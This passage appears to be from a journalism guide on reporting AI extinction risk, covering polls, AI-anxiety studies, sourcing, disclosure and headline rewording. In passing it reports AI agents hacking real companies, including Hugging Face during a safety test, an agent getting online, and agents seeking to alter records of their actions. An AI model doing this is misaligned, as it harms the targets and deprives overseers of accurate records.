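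YouGov has the best polling series because it has used nearly the same wording for years. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults in April how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46 percent were very or somewhat concerned. The figure was 43 percent in November and 41 percent in early 2026, when the question asked about "a technology" rather than AI. In that 2026 survey, 84 percent were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation.

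YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent by September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, going from 45 to 44 percent. Frightening coverage alone doesn't explain this well, because conservatives heard about the warnings too. They may have read different accounts of them, or followed President Trump's lead in dismissing the idea that AI threatens human existence. Liberals may also have grown warier of AI companies for reasons unrelated to extinction.

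The size of the political gap is uncertain. In Politico's poll, 70 percent of Kamala Harris voters and 60 percent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk, a smaller gap than YouGov found. In an October 2025 study of 16 concerns about AI, Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern. The split may be recent, or wider on extinction than on other subjects.

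Even a sudden jump in fear right after the news could have several causes. AI agents had just hacked real companies, and people frightened by that were reacting to the event itself, even if newspapers described it calmly. Data centers had also become an issue in the midterm campaigns, and people were worried about their jobs. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 percent of respondents had followed news of the calls for a slowdown. But comparing them with the rest would not isolate the effect of the coverage, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it.

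A researcher can better estimate the effect of coverage by interviewing the same people before and after it. In an invented example, concern rises from 50 to 62 percent between August and October among people who followed the news, and from 40 to 47 percent among those who did not. The second group's 7-point rise is an estimate of what would have happened anyway, so the coverage would account for about 12 − 7 = 5 points. Comparing the two groups only in October would have given 15. The estimate of 5 is reliable only if both groups would have changed equally without the news.

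The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides a good baseline for later surveys. It covers two surveys that asked the same core questions, one of 1,330 adults in February and March and one of 1,320 in June and July. Annenberg used a probability-based panel, which recruits people at random instead of relying on volunteers. If it asks those questions again, the comparison will be far more useful than another poll with new wording.

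### Therapists, questionnaires and distress

People can tell a poll they are concerned about AI without being distressed by it. The evidence that AI news has made people seriously anxious comes mainly from therapists. *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (Coleman, 2026) collects some of their accounts. Candice Thompson, who practices in Silicon Valley, told the *New York Times* that fears about AI now come up regularly in her work, even with clients outside the technology industry. Another therapist, Mark Wilkes, has written of "techistential dread".

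There is no reason to doubt the therapists' accounts, and therapists see suffering that pollsters miss. But their impressions don't show how common that suffering is, and clients are probably most likely to bring up AI in Silicon Valley. The accounts also mix different fears. Wilkes describes a general unease about whether each advance will help or hurt, which could be about losing a job as easily as about extinction. Coleman predicted that the number of anxious clients would probably "rise exponentially", but a few therapists' impressions can't support that prediction.

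Surveys of AI anxiety can be less informative than they look. In *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)*, Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues (2024) reported that 96 percent of 300 people in Saudi Arabia had a fear of death connected with AI. They recruited volunteers through social media in 2023 and gave them a standard questionnaire of 13 yes-or-no statements, such as "I often think about death, and this causes me anxiety." They changed the questionnaire only by adding a phrase about recent AI development to the start of each statement. No comparison group answered without the phrase, so the study can't separate fear of AI from the ordinary fear of dying.

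The scoring inflates the figures further. Alkhalifah and colleagues report that 79 percent of people suffered from a sense of emptiness, but only 57 percent gave an anxious answer to one of the two statements about emptiness, and 52 percent to the other. The 79 percent must therefore include people who gave an anxious answer to just one statement.

The oddest result comes from combining two of the tables. In one, 143 of the 300 participants said they were unaware of recent AI developments such as ChatGPT. In the other, all but 12 participants have a fear of death. So at least 131 people with this supposed fear of AI said they were unaware of the developments that were meant to have caused it.

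Clinics and therapy companies that publish their own polls on AI anxiety need the same scrutiny, especially since they sell treatment for it. A reporter should at least ask for the wording of the questions, the number of people who answered and how the company found them. A company that surveys its own clients will find a lot of anxiety, because anxious people are more likely to see a therapist.

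Better evidence would be fairly easy to collect. Researchers could give a random sample of people an ordinary anxiety questionnaire that never mentions AI, before and after a surge of AI news. Or a group of clinics could count how many new patients bring up AI unprompted each month. Current evidence supports the claim that some therapists hear about AI more often, but it does not show that extinction warnings have caused a rise in anxiety disorders.

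### Do extinction warnings move people to act?

Some of the people who most want action on AI risk think talk of extinction is a bad way to get it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that such talk has not produced a lasting public movement because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't connect the end of humanity with anything in their own lives. A 2026 blog post, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, adds that a story needs someone to rescue and that extinction leaves no one to rescue.

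Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people. *From catastrophic to concrete*, the Centre for Future Generations' summary of their paper, reports that messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people, and that extinction came last in every demographic group. The researchers work for a think tank, a campaign agency and the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety. They want the public to act on AI risk, so they had no obvious reason to hope that extinction messages would fail. However, the marketers among them had some reason to conclude that the cause needs better marketing.

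This evidence is narrower than it looks because so much of it comes from Seismic. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that safety groups were turning to social media influencers, and cited Seismic's finding that the public ranks extinction lowest among its concerns about AI. The blog post also cites Seismic, for a survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years. Such a steep drop is hard to reconcile with YouGov's American figures. Differences in countries and wording may explain the discrepancy, but anyone quoting the drop should first check that Seismic asked comparable people the same question both times.

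Other small studies suggest the opposite. Noah Wilson had 100 people spend an average of three minutes on educational material about catastrophic AI risks. Afterward, 79 percent said they were more concerned and 80 percent said they were more supportive of federal regulation. The true effect is probably smaller, because there was no comparison group and people were reporting their own change of mind to someone who had just shown them the material. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes an experiment in which vivid stories, especially ones with a human face, seemed to raise concern. If that is right, extinction messages that fail may do so because they are abstract rather than because they are about extinction.

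All of these studies measure what people say, and few people who tell a researcher that they would write to a lawmaker ever do. A 2023 YouGov survey suggests that people can also worry about AI without avoiding it. It found that 63 percent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 percent of people who never used them. Using AI may make people more aware of what it can do, but concern had evidently not stopped these users from using it.

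### When fear is warranted

Even if better studies showed that extinction warnings frighten people, that would be an objection to the warnings only if the fear were out of proportion to the danger. People who learn that their house has a gas leak are also frightened, but they are better off knowing.

Avoiding talk of catastrophe can also do harm. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) lists the failure to talk openly about extinction as one of the ways AI could cause it. It cites an argument that climate scientists may understate their estimates to avoid seeming alarmist, and it recommends checking whether AI researchers feel free to say what they think and whether the public and the experts agree.

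By that standard, the public's fear is partly excessive. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) compared American voters with AI experts. Voters thought existential disasters more likely than the experts did, though both groups thought them less likely than economic or ethical harms but more serious if they happened. The 17 percent of Politico's respondents who called the destruction of humanity almost certain were also far more pessimistic than the typical AI researcher, who in 2023 put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5 percent.

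But 5 percent is a very high chance of everyone dying, and a person who accepts that estimate has good reason to tell Quinnipiac that she is very concerned. The researchers' estimates therefore justify the concern most Americans express, but not the certainty some feel. They don't settle what to do about a person who is frightened for good reason and can't reduce the danger. Her fear may be accurate and still only harm her, which is the best argument for telling people what they can do as well as what might happen.

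## Writing and headlining the story

A reporter who has filled in an evidence table still has to write the article and sum up the main finding in a headline of about ten words. A careless headline can frighten readers more than the evidence justifies or dismiss a danger that many researchers take seriously. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, reading five headlines about extinction made catastrophe seem more plausible to participants.

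### How much AI news is about extinction

Extinction takes up a fairly small share of AI news. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected English-language articles that national outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out the 16,312 articles that described harm from AI and sort the harms into categories. About 7 percent of these articles mentioned existential risks, which included loss of control as well as extinction, while about 51 percent mentioned societal risks, such as job losses and political deception.

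These figures count against Kayser-Bril's charge that companies have flooded the debate with future risks, at least up to 2024. Coverage in the autumn of 2026 may look very different. The researchers could not read roughly three quarters of the articles they found because of paywalls and missing pages, so newspapers that charge for access are probably underrepresented. Results from one country may not hold in another, since *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that coverage of nearly every kind of AI risk varied between countries.

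Most of the coverage isn't gloomy either. In *Covering AI in Danish business*, Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg (2026) read 498 Danish articles from 2025 about companies' use of AI and judged the tone of each headline and subheading. They rated 47 percent positive, 32 percent neutral and 21 percent negative. However, business stories are unlikely to contain extinction warnings, and two of the three researchers work for outlets in the sample.

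Samuel, Khanna and colleagues (2025) started from the view that public fear of AI is often out of proportion to what AI can do, and searched nearly 70,000 headlines for alarmist language. Counting frightening words can show how often editors use them, but not whether the fear is disproportionate, because that depends on how dangerous AI is.

A calm article can still mislead readers. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of three newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil. The study found less hype than critics had assumed, but it repeatedly found what the researchers call "open-ended technological inevitability". A reporter who writes as if nobody could stop powerful AI from arriving has accepted the first premise of the race defense without checking it.

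### Whom reporters quote

Reporters have long relied on companies to explain AI. According to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, a third of the British articles in a 2018 study were based on industry sources, six times as many as were based on government sources.

In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) examined how an article's choice of sources relates to its tone. They coded 208 articles about AI published in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* in the year to June 2022.

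| People cited in the article | Articles | Mostly positive about AI | Mostly negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the AI product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only people without a stake, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

The sources did not necessarily cause the difference, because a reporter covering a product launch will call the company that made the product, and one investigating a biased algorithm will call its critics. But the range of sources was narrow. Someone from a company appeared in 155 of the 208 articles, and an activist appeared in eight.

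Only a few of those articles mentioned a threat to humanity. Since 2023 company sources have been making AI sound dangerous as well as useful, and the remedy is still to quote people from outside the companies. If a story about extinction quotes Amodei, Hubinger and Coxon, all three of its sources work or have worked for Anthropic. Adding a university researcher who disagrees with them, or a victim of one of the summer's hacks, would help more than a fourth person from Anthropic.

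Tech Policy Press' *Interrogating mainstream reporting on artificial intelligence* criticizes another habit, telling AI stories as contests between heroes and villains, such as Anthropic against OpenAI. In a story about broken promises, this framing can make one company's failure look like evidence of its rival's good faith.

### The AI anxiety index

Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024), in *An Alien in the Newsroom*, built an index of how far headlines present AI as a mysterious being beyond human control. They collected 1,682 headlines from ten newspapers in five countries, covering the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. They measured nine features of each headline and combined them into a score from 0 to 10.

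A headline scores higher if AI is its grammatical subject, if the verb normally describes a human action, or if it mentions a danger such as AI escaping control. References to the future and clickbait devices such as questions also raise the score. Naming particular people, places or organizations lowers it.

After ChatGPT's launch, the average score rose by about 11 percent. It fell by 7 percent in the five national papers and rose by 61 percent in the five regional ones, but the regional figure probably exaggerates how much the papers changed. *La Voz de Galicia*, a Spanish paper with the lowest score of the ten, published 79 of roughly 102 regional headlines before the launch and about 156 of 484 afterward. Because its share fell from about three quarters to a third, the regional average would have risen even if every paper had kept its old style. Taken individually, four of the five regional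 papers had score increases of between 16 and 59 percent.

The index measures style, so a headline's score does not show whether it is true. "AI Agents Hack Company" would score high for its subject, verb and danger, but it was accurate in July 2026. "OpenAI's Agents Hacked Hugging Face During a Safety Test" would probably score lower because it names two organizations. It is also a better headline, since readers learn who was responsible. *La Voz de Galicia* wrote about AI in much this way, with local stories, named people and events already happening.

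### What the guides advise

Most advice for journalists on AI was written with exaggerated claims about products in mind. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, published a list of 18 common pitfalls in September 2022, after examining more than 50 articles from five outlets. They warned reporters against treating company spokespeople as neutral, reusing phrases from press releases, and attributing limitations only to "skeptics", as if the limitations were a matter of opinion. The Associated Press, which added a chapter on covering AI to its stylebook in August 2023, tells reporters not to attribute human characteristics to AI systems or refer to them as "he" or "she".

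In *UK journalists too influenced by the tech industry*, a researcher from the 2018 British study recommends asking how a system works, what it can do now and what remains hypothetical. Vestergaard and colleagues suggest using more kinds of sources, testing promises about AI in practice, and giving more space to its limitations and to companies that do not use it.

The guides largely give reporters the same advice, which is to be specific, distrust a company's description of its own product and look for sources outside the industry. This is good advice for extinction claims too, but it isn't enough. Every extinction scenario is hypothetical, so reporters can't tell a careful forecast from a wild one by asking what is hypothetical. They also can't tell from advice to distrust companies what to do when a company warns against its own technology.

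A reporter who applied the guides mechanically might drop the subject as hype. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* comes close to this when it lists "wild claims about possible future existential risks" alongside killer robots as examples of sensationalism. Some such claims are wild, but many researchers take the risk seriously, and a reporter needs evidence to either dismiss or endorse their estimates.

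Reporters also need some judgment to apply the rule against attributing human characteristics to AI, now that agents act on their own. "The agents looked for ways to alter the records of their actions" describes what investigators found, but "The agents were afraid of being caught" adds a feeling that nobody observed.

### From finding to sentence

A story's fairness depends mostly on five choices of wording. The table lists them in the order a writer is likely to face them.

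| Choice | Loose wording | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| State whose probability it is and over what period | AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone | Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent |
| Report what the company did as well as what it said | OpenAI vows to stop unsafe AI work | OpenAI, which promised in September to stop work it cannot safeguard, halted its most advanced training for 11 days after an agent got online |
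| Put the reply next to the charge | Anthropic has abandoned its pledge to pause | Anthropic withdrew its unconditional pledge to pause, arguing that stopping alone would let less careful rivals set the pace |
| Separate "no evidence found" from "did not do it" | Meta leaves its model weights unguarded | Researchers found no published evidence, as of December 2024, that Meta had security controls specifically for its model weights |
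| Date the verdict | No AI company is ready for extreme risks | No company scored above a D+ for existential safety in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index |

A story that gives a probability should also give the period it covers, because readers will otherwise assume one. If the risk were the same every year, a 10 percent chance over a decade would be about 1 percent a year, since 1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105. At that rate, a reader who applied Hubinger's figure to next year alone would overestimate the risk about tenfold, though Hubinger did not claim that the risk is steady. The story should also name the outcome, since many surveys combine extinction with permanent loss of human control.

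An article that compares a company's words with its conduct has to report the promises the company kept as well as those it broke. An article that only repeats the promises is close to advertising, and one that covers only failures has the same selection bias as a campaigner's list. If the reporter could not check whether the company kept a promise, the article should say so.

The company's reply should appear well before the last paragraph, because many readers never reach the end of an article. The company needs to see the exact charge and the evidence for it, with enough time to answer. The reporter should then print its best argument rather than its vaguest sentence. When Politico published Anthropic's draft bill, for example, the company's admission that the wording on state laws needed work was much more informative than its general defense of the draft. The reporter should check the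 reply like any other claim. If the company doesn't answer, the article can give the date the reporter asked.

"We found no evidence" means little unless readers know where the reporter looked. A reporter who has read a company's safety framework and its last three model reports can say so in a clause. The wording should also distinguish a company that declined to answer from one that denied the charge.

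Including dates in the story protects both the company and the outlet. Readers find articles through search engines years later, when the company may have started keeping a promise it had neglected or dropped one it had kept. An editor who updates the text should also check that the headline is still true.

### What the outlet has to gain

Many outlets that report on AI companies also do business with them. The Associated Press licensed part of its archive to OpenAI in July 2023, and Axel Springer, which owns Politico, signed a deal with OpenAI that December. Vox Media announced one in May 2024, days after *Vox* exposed OpenAI's exit agreements. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to help fund new Axios newsrooms in four more cities. Other outlets have the opposite interest. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and The Intercept has also sued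 OpenAI.

A licensing deal can affect an outlet's audience as well as its income. According to IPPR's *ChatGPT draws more on GB News, Al Jazeera, and Marie Claire* (2026), AI companies pay some outlets and prioritize their work, use other outlets' work for free, and leave out those that block access. Publishers have reason to be wary of depending on these deals, since Columbia Journalism Review's *Journalism Zero* describes technology companies' earlier financial support for news as inadequate, sporadic and conditional.

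Grants create a less obvious conflict, because the funder may have nothing to sell. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays for reporters to work in newsrooms, has received money from Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. That foundation also funds work on preventing AI catastrophe, and its main donor was an early investor in Anthropic. A funder that believes AI could kill everyone has a stake in how newspapers cover AI, and so does one that wants more attention for present harms or business benefits. Vestergaard and colleagues disclose that Industriens Fond, a foundation that supports Danish industry, funds the program behind their study of business coverage.

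A story can be accurate despite such interests. Politico's poll on whether AI could destroy humanity, for example, hardly helped its owner's business partner. But readers can't allow for an interest they don't know about. A good model is the short note *Vox* has used in its AI coverage, which discloses Vox Media's agreement with OpenAI and a grant to one of *Vox*'s sections from a foundation whose major funder invested early in Anthropic. Such a note should appear near the top of the article, name the company or funder, and disclose whether that organization influenced the choice of subject or saw a draft. Reporters who own shares in Anthropic, which have traded since November, should also disclose them or not cover the company.

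Outlets also profit from alarm because frightening headlines attract readers. A disclosure can't fix that, but an editor can check the headline against the evidence before publication.

### "Terrified"

Landymore's September 18, 2026 story had the headline "The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI." It was based on the Politico poll, in which respondents rated the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, not how they felt about it.

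| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17% |
| Significant risk | 20% |
| Moderate risk | 26% |
| Very small risk or none | 22% |
| Other answers, presumably including "don't know" | about 15% |

Only 37 percent of people chose one of the top two answers, so even if all of them were terrified, they wouldn't be a majority. Reaching a majority requires counting people who called the risk moderate. The word "now" also suggests a change, which one poll can't show.

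Landymore's article is more accurate than its headline. Its second sentence correctly reports the finding as a belief that there is at least a moderate chance of destruction. Both Landymore and Anadolu Agency rounded the 63 percent to "about two thirds", which is slightly too high. The margin of error of 2.2 points gives a range of 60.8 to 65.2 percent, so "more than six in ten" would be safer. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* (2026) also treated the poll as a measure of feeling, ranging from "hate to fear", but sensibly added that majority opinion is a poor guide to whether the danger is real.

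A fairer version could read:

> **Most Americans See at Least a Moderate Risk That AI Could Destroy Humanity**
>
> Sixty-three percent of American adults think there is at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, according to a Politico poll of 2,064 people on September 13–15. Seventeen percent called it almost certain, while 22 percent saw a very small risk or none. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the typical researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5 percent.

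This headline is still alarming because the finding is alarming. "Few Americans Are Certain AI Will Destroy Humanity" would also be accurate, but it would leave out the more important result. CBS News fit both halves of its poll result into one headline, reporting that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

A headline can also exaggerate indifference. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported a survey of 3,008 registered voters. Twenty-seven percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 25 percent of all the voters thought so but did not list AI among their two most important issues. A person can care a good deal about AI and still put the cost of living and health care first, so a more accurate headline would be "A Quarter of Voters Think AI Is Likely to Cause Human Extinction but Put Other Issues First."

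### "Not serious"

In the headline of an article published on September 10, 2026, Shultz accused the AI industry and its allies of not being "serious about slowing down". He writes an opinion newsletter and is entitled to his judgment. A news reporter would need to prove the same charge, and the headline would be hard to defend because it treats rival companies as a single group, is about their intentions, and cites nothing that any of them did.

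The evidence was also more mixed than the headline implied. OpenAI had disclosed a two-week stop to some of its training in August, and the day before had promised to slow or stop work it could not safeguard. Some of the article's material, such as the companies' Pentagon contracts, may reflect badly on them but has little to do with whether they would slow down. Shultz was more careful elsewhere in the piece. He acknowledged "legitimate worries" about AI in his subtitle and wanted harder evidence from Coxon about what he had seen at Anthropic.

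Two days later Amodei called for a slowdown, so a reporter returning to the charge in December would have a specific statement to test. The result could read:

> **Anthropic, Which Urged an AI Slowdown, Says It Has Delayed One Training Run**
>
> Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that AI companies must slow down. On November 30 he said Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which he called "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. As of December 5, nobody outside the company had confirmed that training would otherwise have started sooner. Anthropic released two models in November. It has also begun to admit outside evaluators, as it promised in September.

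Readers who think Anthropic is hypocritical and readers who think it is trying will both find support in this paragraph. OpenAI, whose pauses came after incidents, would need its own paragraph. For xAI, the reporter could write only that she had found no promise to slow down, and say where she had looked.
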